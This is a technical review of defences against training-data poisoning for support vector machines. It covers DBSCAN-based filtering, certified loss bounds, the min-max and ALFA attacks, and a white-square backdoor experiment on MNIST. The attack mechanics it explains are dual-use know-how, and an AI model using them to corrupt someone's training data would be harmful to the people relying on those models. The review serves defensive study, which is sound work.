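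The three real datasets that Ding and colleagues use have between 1,520 and 8,124 points, including the test data. Even the highest permitted value of ε requires about 220 million points. For D = 2, the accuracy condition requires over 22,000 points even if δ is nearly as large as the whole domain.

The accuracy condition is stricter than necessary, because the theorem only needs each ball to contain more than m points, whether or not its share of the points is accurate. Suppose 400 balls of radius δ/2 cover the domain, each with a probability of about 0.25%, and m = 5. Any ball of radius δ contains the half-size ball that covers its centre, so it is enough for every half-size ball to contain more than five points. With 7,400 points, each half-size ball gets 18.5 on average, and the chance that any of them gets five or fewer is below 10%.

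However, a better proof cannot remove the exponential dependence on D. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10δ has room for 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) non-overlapping balls of radius δ, so putting six points in each ball takes about 59 million points.

### From dense balls to one cluster

Ding and colleagues apply the sampling theorem to DBSCAN under these assumptions:

- The domain is connected, and every poisoned point lies more than δ from it.
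- The domain has a smooth boundary whose radius of curvature is at least δ everywhere.
- There are fewer poisoned points than clean ones.
- The number of clean points satisfies the sampling theorem.

They conclude that, with r = δ and MinPts = m, the largest cluster is exactly the clean data. The number of poisoned points z matters only in the third assumption, so the result would hold even if 90% of the data were poisoned. A real defender doesn't know δ and has to choose r from z instead.

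The proof includes arguments that every clean point is a core or border point and that no poisoned point is within r of a clean one. Its last step is the assertion that the clean points form a single cluster because the domain is connected, but this does not follow from the density of the balls.

Suppose the domain is a line segment from 0 to 15, δ is 1 and m is 5. Six clean points lie very close together at each of 0, 1.5, 3 and so on up to 15. Every interval of length 2 inside the segment contains at least one clump, so every ball of radius δ holds more than five points, as required. But neighbouring clumps are 1.5 apart and DBSCAN links points only up to 1 apart, so it finds 11 clusters of six points each. If an attacker puts seven points together at 20, they form the largest cluster, and the filter deletes all 66 clean points.

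A random sample from an evenly filled segment would almost never look like this, so the example reveals a gap in the proof but does not disprove the theorem.

The gap closes if every ball of radius δ/2 inside the domain contains more than m points and DBSCAN still runs with r = δ. Every position on a path through the domain between two clean points then has a clean point within δ/2, so balls of radius δ/2 around the clean points cover the path. Since the path is unbroken, these balls form a chain in which each touches or overlaps the next. Their centres are core points, because the ball of radius δ around each one contains an entire ball of radius δ/2, and therefore more than m points. Consecutive centres in the chain are at most δ apart, so DBSCAN links them.

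The same change fixes a problem near the boundary. The published proof places each clean point there inside a dense ball of radius δ, but the centre of that ball need not be a clean point, so the clean point may have no core point within distance δ. If the clean point lies in a dense ball of radius δ/2, it is a core point itself.

The repaired argument also requires that the centres of the half-size balls that fit inside the domain form a connected region. Limiting the boundary's curvature does not ensure this. For example, a dumbbell-shaped domain can have a gently curved boundary but a neck narrower than δ, where few clean points may fall.

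Using δ/2 instead of δ multiplies the count condition by 2^D and the accuracy condition by 4^D. For D = 2, the 450 million points increase to about seven billion. For D = 10, the factors are about a thousand and a million, respectively.

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Ding and colleagues justify the distance assumption by arguing that flipping a point's label puts it further than the optimal margin from the domain of its new class. This is true if the classes are well separated, but if they overlap, a flipped point from the overlap lies inside the domain of its new class, so its distance is zero.

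An attacker who adds new points can also choose positions closer than δ. A single such point does little harm to a hard-margin SVM, because it narrows the margin by at most about δ, but a chain of points can do much more. With MinPts = 5, two poisoned points at each step of length δ are enough to keep the chain connected, so about 20 points can cross a gap of 10δ. With a smaller r, the attacker needs more points to cross the same gap, but the clean data must also be denser. For D = 2, halving r quadruples the number in the count condition.

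The assumptions about the domain's shape are also restrictive. A square fails the smoothness condition because the radius of curvature at a corner is zero, although this is probably easy to work around. The mushroom dataset is a more serious problem because its features are all zeros and ones, so the points lie on separate corners of a cube, not in a connected region. A class with two distinct groups, like sevens with and without a crossbar, isn't connected either.

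Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is probably far too conservative, because it requires the filter to remove every poisoned point, and a defence can work well without doing that. The theory predicts that filtering gets harder as the intrinsic dimension rises, and their experiments on synthetic data show the same trend. However, their datasets are much too small for the theorem to apply, so it does not explain the accuracy they measured.

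### Statistical theory of DBSCAN

Statisticians have studied when DBSCAN finds the true clusters in random data that no attacker has poisoned. They define a cluster as a connected region where the probability density exceeds a chosen level.

*Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (Jiang, 2017) analyses the original DBSCAN algorithm for data on a low-dimensional curved surface in a space with many features. It proves separately that different clusters stay apart and that all the sample points in a true cluster end up together. The proof by Ding and colleagues lacks the kind of step that the second result provides. This second result requires MinPts to grow at least as fast as (log n)² and a surface without a boundary, such as a sphere.

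The error in Jiang's theorem is the largest distance by which the estimated and true clusters differ. If the density falls off linearly at the cluster's edge and the surface has dimension d, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 16 times as much data for d = 2 and 4,096 times as much for d = 10. The amount of data DBSCAN needs therefore depends on the intrinsic dimension, as in the sampling theorem.

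DBSCAN may also split a true cluster or find clusters that do not exist. Jiang corrects this by running DBSCAN again with a slightly larger radius and merging any clusters that the second run joins. A defender could use this step to rejoin parts of a clean class that were split, but it might also merge nearby poison into the class.

Wang, Lu and Rinaldo (2017), in *DBSCAN*, study a variant that counts neighbours within a distance h but links core points up to 2h apart. With h = δ/2, this is close to the repair described above. One of their results covers clusters whose density drops suddenly at the edge, the case most like a clean domain with nothing around it. If the clusters are at least σ apart, h can be as large as σ/4, but it must be at least on the order of (log n / (n g²))^(1/d), where g is the size of the drop. The necessary sample size therefore grows as (1/σ)^d, apart from a logarithmic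 factor, and Wang and colleagues prove that this is close to the best any method can do.

Their guarantee covers only regions more than 2h inside a cluster, whereas Ding and colleagues' theorem guarantees that filtering keeps every clean point, including those near the edge. This difference matters for an SVM because the points nearest the other class determine its boundary.

It is also harder to prove that DBSCAN works because it uses the same distance to count neighbours and to link points. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, analyse a related algorithm that runs through every radius. If the linking distance is at least √2 times the counting distance, the minimum number of neighbours needs to be only on the order of d log n. If the distances are equal, as in DBSCAN, their proof requires about 2^d times as many. For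 1,500 points in ten dimensions, d log n is about 73, while the larger number is about 75,000, far more than the whole dataset. Chaudhuri and colleagues left open whether the smaller number is enough when the distances are equal. Ding and colleagues use a MinPts of 5, which is far below both numbers.

These results can help a defender because adding points never breaks a link between existing ones. If the clean data form one cluster at a given radius, poisoned points cannot split it. The attacker can only add points to that cluster or build a larger one.

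### A limit on the damage from any attack

Some restriction on the attacker is essential. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that an attacker who can freely choose a single poisoned point can give an undefended linear or logistic regression any weights they want. A filter restricts the attacker by accepting only points in a set F, which Steinhardt and colleagues call the feasible set.

Their certificate is an approximate upper bound on the test loss after any attack with a poisoned fraction p. They derive it as follows:

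1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. This assumes that the dataset is large enough, and the model regularised enough, for the two to be close.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. Since a loss is never negative, this can only raise the total.
3. Suppose that the defender trains on all the clean points, including those the filter deletes. This assumes that the deleted clean points have little effect on the model.

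The trained model now minimises the same total loss that appears in the bound. The attacker wants to choose poisoned points that make this minimum as large as possible. If the model is fixed first, the worst attack consists of many copies of one point, the accepted point with the highest loss. For any model θ, the quantity

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + p × the highest loss of θ on any point in F

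is therefore an upper bound. Because U is convex when the loss is convex, an algorithm can efficiently search for the model that gives the lowest bound. The average hinge loss also limits the error rate, since every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1.

For example, suppose 400 clean points lie on a line, with 100 negatives at each of −2 and −1 and 100 positives at each of 1 and 2. The class centroids are −1.5 and 1.5. If the filter uses these centroids and accepts points within 1 of their class centroid, every accepted negative is at most −0.5 and every accepted positive is at least 0.5. If regularisation plays no role, the model w = 2, b = 0 has zero loss on all the clean points and any points the filter accepts, so the bound is zero.

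If the filter accepts points up to 2 away, a negative point can lie at 0.5 and a positive point at −0.5. The lowest bound then comes from w = 1, b = 0, which has a loss of 1.5 on each of those points. With 100 poisoned points, p is 0.25 and the bound is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. An attacker can raise the total loss to this level by putting 50 poisoned points in each position. But training then gives w = 1 and b = 0, which classifies every clean point correctly. The bound is loose here because it includes the loss on the poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues note that the bound is tighter when the model fits the poisoned points well.

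The calculation also produces an attack, known as the min-max attack. The algorithm starts with a model whose weights are all zero. It then repeatedly finds the highest-loss point that the filter accepts, adds it to the poisoned set and updates the model. The final poisoned set is the attack, and the lowest value of U reached during the process is the bound. For a filter with a fixed rule, the gap between the bound and the total loss this attack causes shrinks to zero as the number of poisoned points grows. Koh and colleagues later improved the attack.

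### Known and estimated centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues tested an SVM protected by both the sphere (L2) and slab filters. They used 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, 1,800 images of dogs and fish (the Dogfish dataset), and two text datasets. At first they let the filters use the true class centroids.

With a poisoned fraction of 30%, the certificates limit the error rate to 7% on MNIST and 10% on Dogfish. No attack tested in the paper raised the error rate above 4%. The paper's own attack caused more loss than flipping labels or moving the poisoned points by gradient ascent. On MNIST, it placed most of the poisoned points at nearly the same location on the edge of the feasible set.

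| Dataset | Centroids | Poisoned fraction | Clean test error | Test error after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Known | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Known | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | Known | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The IMDB reviews are much easier to attack, even though the filter uses the true centroids. Each of the 25,000 reviews has 89,527 features, one for each word. Most words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so they enlarge the feasible set without separating the classes. The bounds for text are also less precise because they allow fractions of words, whereas a poisoned review must consist of whole words. The IMDB problem was too large for the solver to handle whole words even approximately.

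Estimating the centroids from poisoned data weakens the filter considerably. Suppose each class makes up half the clean data and the attacker adds all the poison to one class, at a single location. With a poisoned fraction of 30%, the poison is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of that class. The class centroid moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison, so a sphere filter with a fixed radius accepts points 1.6 times as far from the true centroid as before. At 3%, the factor is only 1.06. For the slab filter, moving a centroid also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. On MNIST, this let the attacker place points far beyond the opposite class.

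Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST was still safe with a poisoned fraction of up to 5%, with a bound of 0.12 on the training loss. This calculation is less rigorous than the one with fixed centroids, because it uses random sampling to look for the worst mixture of poisoned points and may miss it.

The method needs the clean data, so it is useful for assessing a filter while it is being designed. A company that has already collected poisoned data cannot use it to find out how much damage the poison has done.

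### Why DBSCAN has no such certificate

Nobody seems to have computed a certificate of this kind for DBSCAN. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues needs an efficient way to find the accepted point with the highest loss.

The maximum hinge loss of an accepted point would be easy to bound for a simplified version of DBSCAN in which the defender fixes r and determines the core points from clean data alone. The filter then accepts a new point only if it lies within r of a core point in the main cluster. Moving a distance r from a core point raises the hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so the algorithm would only have to check each core point and add r‖w‖. The feasible set would not be convex, but the bound does not require convexity.

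In the real filter, poisoned points can become core points and allow others to join the cluster. Whether the filter accepts a poisoned point depends on where the others are, so the algorithm would have to choose all their positions together. The poisoned points can also affect r, because the defender adjusts r until the largest cluster has the desired size.

For a fixed r, a crude bound is possible if the largest cluster contains clean points. A chain of z poisoned points can extend at most z · r from the clean data, so one could compute the bound by allowing poisoned points anywhere within that distance. With 30 poisoned points among 1,000 clean ones, this adds at most 0.9r‖w‖ to the bound, compared with 0.03r‖w‖ for the simplified filter. The addition grows with the square of the number of poisoned points, so the bound soon becomes useless.

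### Data that resist poisoning without a filter

Some datasets are hard to poison even without a defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks, including min-max, on undefended linear SVMs with a poisoned fraction of 3%. The attacks usually did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets.

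The table compares the damage to two ratios, both measured along the clean SVM's weight vector. The first is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. The second is the same distance divided by the width of the range in which the attacker may place points.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase after the best attack, in percentage points | Distance between means / spread | Distance between means / attacker's range |
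|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without 3% of points, those near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low clean error does not mean that a dataset is safe. Removing the emails near the boundary almost eliminated the clean error on Enron, but the attack remained just as effective. Suya and colleagues computed both measures only on points that the clean SVM classified correctly, so the classes in Adult look more separate than they would if the many misclassified points were included.

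Suya and colleagues also work out the best attack for a simple model in which each class has a normal distribution on a line and the classifier's weight is either 1 or −1. The attacker needs to place points at only two locations, the opposite ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each. If the range is wide enough, the attack reverses the classifier.

Suppose that the class means are at −2 and 2, the spread is negligible, and the attacker can place points between −u and u. The correct classifier has zero loss on the clean data and a loss of 1 + u on every poisoned point. The reversed classifier has zero loss on the poisoned points but an average loss of 3 on the clean data. If the poisoned fraction is 3%, training therefore selects the reversed classifier once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 3, that is, when u exceeds 99. If the means are at −10 and 10, u must exceed about 366. A real SVM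 can shrink its weight towards zero, which this model does not allow, so an attack might succeed with a smaller u.

For general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate after the best attack. For the hinge loss it is

average clean loss + p × (1 + the attacker's range),

where the range is in units of the classifier's score. This is a looser version of the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues, with the clean SVM as the model θ. To see what it gives in practice, suppose that the class means have scores of −1 and 1. With the ratios in the table, the attacker's range is about 8.7 for the digits 1 and 7, and a poisoned fraction of 3% adds 0.29 to the bound. For Enron the range is about 200, and the same fraction adds 6. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound says nothing about Enron.

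Filtering helps partly by limiting which points an attacker can add. When Suya and colleagues protected the Enron dataset with the sphere and slab filters, the second measure rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to its value for the digits 4 and 9. But the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters, compared with 34.8% without them. The filters left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18, which may explain why they helped so little. These comparisons cover only a few datasets, and Suya and colleagues describe them as correlations.

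For targeted attacks, the Lethal Dose Conjecture relates the number of poisoned points a dataset can tolerate to how easy the target is to learn. If the most data-efficient method needs k clean examples to classify the target correctly, a dataset of N points should tolerate on the order of N/k poisoned ones. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, that would be about 200, up to a constant factor. The conjecture allows the attacker to delete and modify points as well as add them, so it may underestimate how many poisoned points a dataset can tolerate when the attacker can only add them. It is also hard to apply because k is usually unknown. The bounds of Gupta and colleagues do not need k, but they cover only label flips.

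## Tests with attacks not built against DBSCAN

No certificate covers DBSCAN, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. In most of the experiments, the attacker tries to damage the SVM but does not try to evade a density-based filter. Good results show that the filter stops existing attacks, which is useful because many attackers will use ready-made tools. However, these results do not bound the damage that an attacker who knows about the filter could do.

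### Curie on handwritten digits

Laishram and Phoha trained a linear SVM on 1,250 MNIST images each of the digits 0 and 1. They used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues to create up to 125 poisoned points, and measured the results by ten-fold cross-validation. The false positive rate is the share of negative items that the classifier classifies as positive.

| Poisoned fraction | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with Curie | False positives without filter | False positives with Curie |
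|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 2% | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.086 | 0.017 |
| 3% | 0.934 | 0.991 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| 4% | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 0.851 | 0.990 | 0.221 | 0.019 |

Curie removed almost all the damage and reduced accuracy on clean data very little. The figures for the undefended SVM may slightly overstate the damage, because the paper mentions no separate clean test set. If the held-out folds contained poisoned points, the SVM's correct predictions on those points were counted as errors. But poisoned points made up less than 5% of the data and accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, so this could explain only about a third of the drop.

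Laishram and Phoha set out to compare Curie with an outlier-detection algorithm, but they report a comparison only with the undefended SVM. A simpler filter might have done just as well on these digits. They also don't report how many poisoned and clean points Curie deleted.

A second test used 1,500 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For three classes, Curie adds two label coordinates instead of one. Accuracy on clean data without the filter was 0.978. With 125 poisoned points (2.8%), it was 0.918 without the filter and 0.961 with it. Curie therefore recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy, a weaker result than in the two-class test, where the poisoned fraction was lower.

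The third experiment varied ω, the weight of the label coordinate, with 2% poison.

| ω | Accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.961 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.992 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.917 | 0.150 |

Laishram and Phoha's conclusion that Curie is not very sensitive to ω holds between 100 and 5,000, but at 1 and at 10,000 the filtered SVM did worse than the undefended one, which scored 0.957. The result at ω = 1 is low because pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a label coordinate of 1 has little effect and Curie deletes unusual images whatever their labels.

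The drop at 10,000 is puzzling. Curie uses z-scores, which stay the same if every score is multiplied by the same number, so doubling ω should change almost nothing once the label coordinate outweighs the pixels. Laishram and Phoha don't explain the drop, which could be due to an error or an unlucky random sample.

### A retest of Curie by other researchers

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, compared Curie with their own defence, FLORAL, which repeatedly flips the labels of influential points during training to make the SVM less sensitive to them. On the Moon dataset, which consists of two interlocking crescents in the plane, the attacker flipped the labels of the points furthest from the boundary. On MNIST, with the digits 1 and 7, the attacker flipped the labels of points that strongly influenced the SVM. The table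 shows the average accuracy at the end of training over five runs, with an RBF kernel.

| Labels flipped | Moon, plain SVM | Moon, Curie | MNIST, plain SVM | MNIST, Curie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 0.957 | 0.903 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.920 | 0.974 |
| 15% | 0.823 | 0.858 | not reported | not reported |
| 20% | 0.771 | 0.763 | not reported | not reported |
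| 25% | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.741 | 0.822 |

On MNIST, Curie helped at every level of poisoning and came close to FLORAL, which reached 0.830 with 25% of labels flipped. On Moon, it often did harm, even though Bal and colleagues matched its threshold to the true share of flipped labels. Moon's crescents lie close together, so DBSCAN may have put both classes in the same cluster, where Curie can't tell which labels were flipped.

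A third dataset had 20,000 film reviews, each represented by 768 features from the language model RoBERTa. Curie made no practical difference there. With 40% of the labels flipped, the plain SVM scored 0.858 and Curie 0.859.

### Largest-cluster filtering against four other filters

Ding and colleagues compared their version of DBSCAN with four of the filters that Koh and colleagues had studied: L2, slab, loss and k-nearest-neighbour. They also tested a robust SVM whose loss levels off for points far on the wrong side of the boundary. They ran every experiment 20 times, with both a linear and an RBF kernel.

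The tests used three public datasets: Letter (1,520 points and 16 features), Mushrooms (8,124 points and 112 features) and Satimage (2,236 points and 36 features). The poisoned fraction ranged from 4% to 10%. The two attacks were min-max, which adds high-loss points, and ALFA, which flips labels.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert introduced ALFA in 2012. The attacker may flip a fixed number of labels, and chooses the new labels y′ to maximise

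the sum over all training points of (loss of the clean SVM on (x, y′) − loss of the retrained SVM on (x, y′)).

The first term favours labels that contradict the clean SVM. The second favours labels that a new SVM can fit, because wrong labels that no boundary can fit are less likely to move the boundary in the direction the attacker wants. ALFA trains an SVM on the current labels, picks the flips that most increase the sum for that SVM, and repeats, which avoids trying every combination of flips.

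Suppose the negatives are at −2 and −1, the positives are at 1 and 2, one flip is allowed, and there is no regularisation. ALFA's objective is the loss on the flipped data under the clean SVM minus the loss under the retrained one. Flipping the point at 1 gives it a loss of 2 under the clean SVM, and a new boundary at 1.5 fits all the labels, so the difference is 2. Flipping the point at 2 gives it a loss of 3, but the best new SVM still has a total loss of 2, so the difference is only 1. The first flip therefore scores higher, although the second would do more damage because the retrained SVM would label everything negative. Like other practical attacks, ALFA maximises a convenient substitute for the test error.

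The next table shows how well each filter identified the poisoned points, as a range over the four poisoned fractions. The F1 score combines precision (the share of deleted points that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned points that the filter deleted).

| Dataset and attack | DBSCAN | L2 | Loss | Slab | k-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, ALFA | 1.00 | 0.39–0.60 | below 0.1 to 0.70 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
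| Letter, min-max | 1.00 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.19 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Mushrooms, ALFA | 0.72–0.86 | 0.34–0.40 | below 0.1 to 0.60 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Mushrooms, min-max | 0.72–0.87 | 0.65–0.69 | below 0.1 to 0.37 | 0.17–0.30 | below 0.1 to 0.17 |
| Satimage, ALFA | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.41–0.71 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Satimage, min-max | 0.95–0.98 | 0.63–0.88 | 0.34–0.52 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.52 |

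Deleting the right number of points at random would score between 0.04 and 0.09, so a score below 0.1 may be no better than chance. DBSCAN did best or tied for best in every setting. Its lead was large on Letter, but L2 did equally well against ALFA on Satimage and only slightly worse against min-max on Mushrooms with 4% poison. On the real datasets, SVMs trained after DBSCAN filtering were more accurate than those trained with other defences.

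DBSCAN probably scores lower on Mushrooms because it deletes clean points rather than because it misses poisoned ones. A filter that removed all the poison and 3.1% of the clean data would score 0.72, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.87 at the four poisoned fractions, which are exactly DBSCAN's scores against the min-max attack. The same calculation with 0.4% reproduces the min-max scores on Satimage. The mushroom features are all zeros and ones, so distances jump from one value to the next and the defender can't adjust the size of the largest cluster smoothly.

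### Why DBSCAN did better than nearest neighbours

The min-max attack tends to produce tight clumps, and with k = 5 a clump of six points is enough to get past the k-nearest-neighbour filter. With 1,000 clean points, even a poisoned fraction of 4% gives the attacker 40 points. DBSCAN deletes a clump like this if it is separate from the largest cluster.

Label flips cause a different problem for the k-nearest-neighbour filter. It measures distances across the whole training set, so flipping a point's label doesn't change its score.

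Ding and colleagues run DBSCAN on each class separately, so flipped points can't join the main cluster if the gap between the classes is wider than r. The perfect scores on Letter suggest a clear gap between its classes.

### How fair the comparison was

In these tests, Ding and colleagues set r using the true number of poisoned points. Suppose a real defender expects 10% of the points to be poisoned but only 4% are. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned point as more suspicious than every clean one would then delete six clean points for every four poisoned ones, and its F1 score would be 0.57. Expecting 4% when 10% are poisoned gives the same score but is probably worse for the SVM, because it leaves 60% of the poisoned points in the data.

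The other filters may have had the same help. L2 scored 1.00 on Satimage at three poisoned fractions, which is possible only if it deleted almost exactly the right number of points each time. The results may therefore be a fair comparison of how the filters rank points, but they give little indication of how well any of them would work when the defender has to guess how many points to delete.

The min-max attack also favours DBSCAN because Koh and colleagues designed it to place points where filters such as L2 and slab accept them, but not to get points past DBSCAN. Low scores for L2 and slab are therefore expected. ALFA is a fairer test because it does not take any of the filters into account, and DBSCAN still clearly outperformed the other filters on Letter and Mushrooms.

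Slab's results under ALFA are odd, however. Slab measures distance along the line between the class centroids, so it should be good at spotting points with flipped labels, which lie in the other class. Yet it scored below 0.1 on all three datasets, even on Satimage, where L2 was nearly perfect. The flipped points may have been far off to one side, or slab's threshold may have been poor.

Ding and colleagues used synthetic data to test the effect of intrinsic dimension. They drew 5,000 points from each of two surfaces defined by random polynomials and used 30% for training and 70% for testing. In 100 dimensions, most methods became much less accurate as the polynomials' degree rose from 25 to 65. With the degree fixed at 40, raising the number of dimensions from 50 to 200 had less effect.

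They take this as support for their sampling theorem, but they use the degree only as a rough indicator of the doubling dimension, which is hard to compute. A higher-degree polynomial can bend more often without having more independent directions. More bends may also make the classes harder to separate, which would lower accuracy even without an attack.

No one seems to have independently retested the largest-cluster rule, as Bal and colleagues did for Curie. All three real datasets were also small. Larger ones would sample each class more densely, which should help DBSCAN, but they would also give an attacker more poisoned points at the same fraction.

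### Measuring distance from trusted data

Nearest-neighbour filtering can work much better if the defender has some data that the attacker cannot alter. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, measured how far each new point lay from trusted points with the same label. Clustering poisoned points together then doesn't help them pass the filter, because they no longer count as each other's neighbours.

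One set of tests used a linear classifier trained with squared loss, which is similar to a linear SVM. On the Spambase email dataset, a gradient attack with 20% poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering by the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted neighbour reduced it to 11.4%. On the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.0%.

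The attack was easy to detect because its objective did not keep the poisoned points near the clean data. In a two-dimensional illustration by Paudice and colleagues, the class centres are at −1.5 and 1.5 along one axis, and the attacker can place the poisoned point anywhere in a square from −4 to 4. The search moves the point to the edge of the square.

The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, gave mixed results. On Spambase it did slightly better than the other filters, but on the digits it did worst, with errors of 7.9% to 15.5% at 20% poison, depending on the threshold. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor result on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 features. DBSCAN also relies on density, which is a reason for caution about applying it to raw images.

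The amount of trusted data weakens these results. In the experiments, the trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails or 800 images), although Paudice and colleagues describe their method as needing only a small trusted sample. A defender with that many trusted, labelled examples could train on them instead. Judging by the results on clean data, the error would be about 11.2% on Spambase and 3.7% on the digits, both lower than the errors after filtering.

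Label flips did less damage than the gradient attack but were harder to detect. With 20% random flips on Spambase, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one, so most of the damage remained.

### Relabelling and reweighting

A defender can relabel suspicious points instead of deleting them. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes giving a point the label that most of its nearest neighbours have. The method relies on attackers flipping points far from the boundary, where nearly all clean neighbours have the same label. It may change correct labels where the classes overlap.

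In tests by Bal and colleagues, relabelling scored 0.977 on MNIST with 10% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.920 for the plain SVM. But it lowered accuracy on clean Moon data from 0.968 to 0.881, and on the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it scored 0.706, compared with the plain SVM's 0.858. If flipped labels form a majority in a neighbourhood, relabelling spreads them to clean points.

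Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, keep every point but give suspicious ones less weight. They measure local intrinsic dimensionality, which is how quickly the number of neighbours grows as a ball around a point expands. If doubling the radius quadruples the number of points inside the ball, the value is 2. Their version, K-LID, measures distances in the kernel space.

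The weight of a point depends on how much more likely its K-LID value is among clean points than among poisoned ones. The SVM multiplies the penalty for violating the margin by this weight, so low-weight points have less influence on the trained classifier. To compute the weights, a defender needs to know how K-LID values are distributed among poisoned points, which probably means simulating an attack, and a different attack might produce different values.

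Weerasinghe and colleagues report that their method reduced error rates by 10% on average. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they tested it on five datasets against five label-flipping attacks. The attacks were ALFA, a variant that tries to tilt the boundary as far as possible, and three simpler ones that flip the points furthest from the boundary, the points nearest to it, or random points.

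The results were less impressive in the retest by Bal and colleagues. On MNIST, the K-LID method scored 0.945 with 10% of labels flipped, better than the plain SVM but worse than Curie's 0.974. With 25% flipped it scored 0.712, below the plain SVM's 0.741.

### When a short distance is the warning sign

Nearest-neighbour filters usually delete points that are far from others, but Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, delete points whose average distance to their neighbours is short. They defend against Beta Poisoning, a fast attack by Cinà and colleagues that puts mislabelled points where the other class is densest. The poisoned points lie so close together that this short distance identifies them.

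Gulciftci and Gursoy tested four defences with 20% poison, on the digits 4 and 6 and on photographs of airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10:

- The first deletes points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is below a threshold. It had an F1 score of 1.0 on both datasets.
- Another deletes points that lie too close to the centroid of the opposite class. It also scored 1.0 on both.
- A third replaces that distance threshold with k-means clustering, and scored 1.0 on the digits and 0.976 on the photographs.
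- The last looks for points whose nearest neighbours mostly have one label while a wider circle of neighbours mostly has the other. It scored only 0.682 and 0.764, because it deleted many clean points.

Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the parameters that gave each defence its highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. For the first defence, thresholds between 3 and 5 worked on both datasets, while lower ones missed poisoned points and higher ones deleted clean data. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test attacks designed to evade the defences, leaving that to future work.

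A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to delete the points with the longest neighbour distances or those with the shortest. The largest-cluster rule avoids this choice because it deletes both isolated points and small dense clumps. It should work well against Beta Poisoning if the classes are far enough apart, but neither Gulciftci and Gursoy nor Ding and colleagues tested that combination.

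### Random flips and backdoors

The choice of attack strongly affects how good a defence looks. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much simple attacks damage an undefended model. They trained a linear SVM on 8,000 images of all ten MNIST digits. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 81.3%, and flipping 20% lowered it to 79.1%. The gradient attack on Curie's dataset lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points with 5% poison. Although the tasks differ, the comparison suggests that random flips are a weak test of a filter.

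Khan and Abusager also tested a backdoor attack, which makes the model misclassify only images with a certain mark. They added a small white square to the corner of some training images and labelled those images 0. With 5% poison, the SVM classified 99.6% of marked test images as 0, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

The DBSCAN experiments on SVMs measure accuracy on ordinary test data, which would barely reveal such an attack. Apart from the square, the poisoned images are ordinary images of other digits with the wrong label, so a filter that detects label flips might catch them, but this has not been tested.

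### Recent uses of DBSCAN outside SVMs

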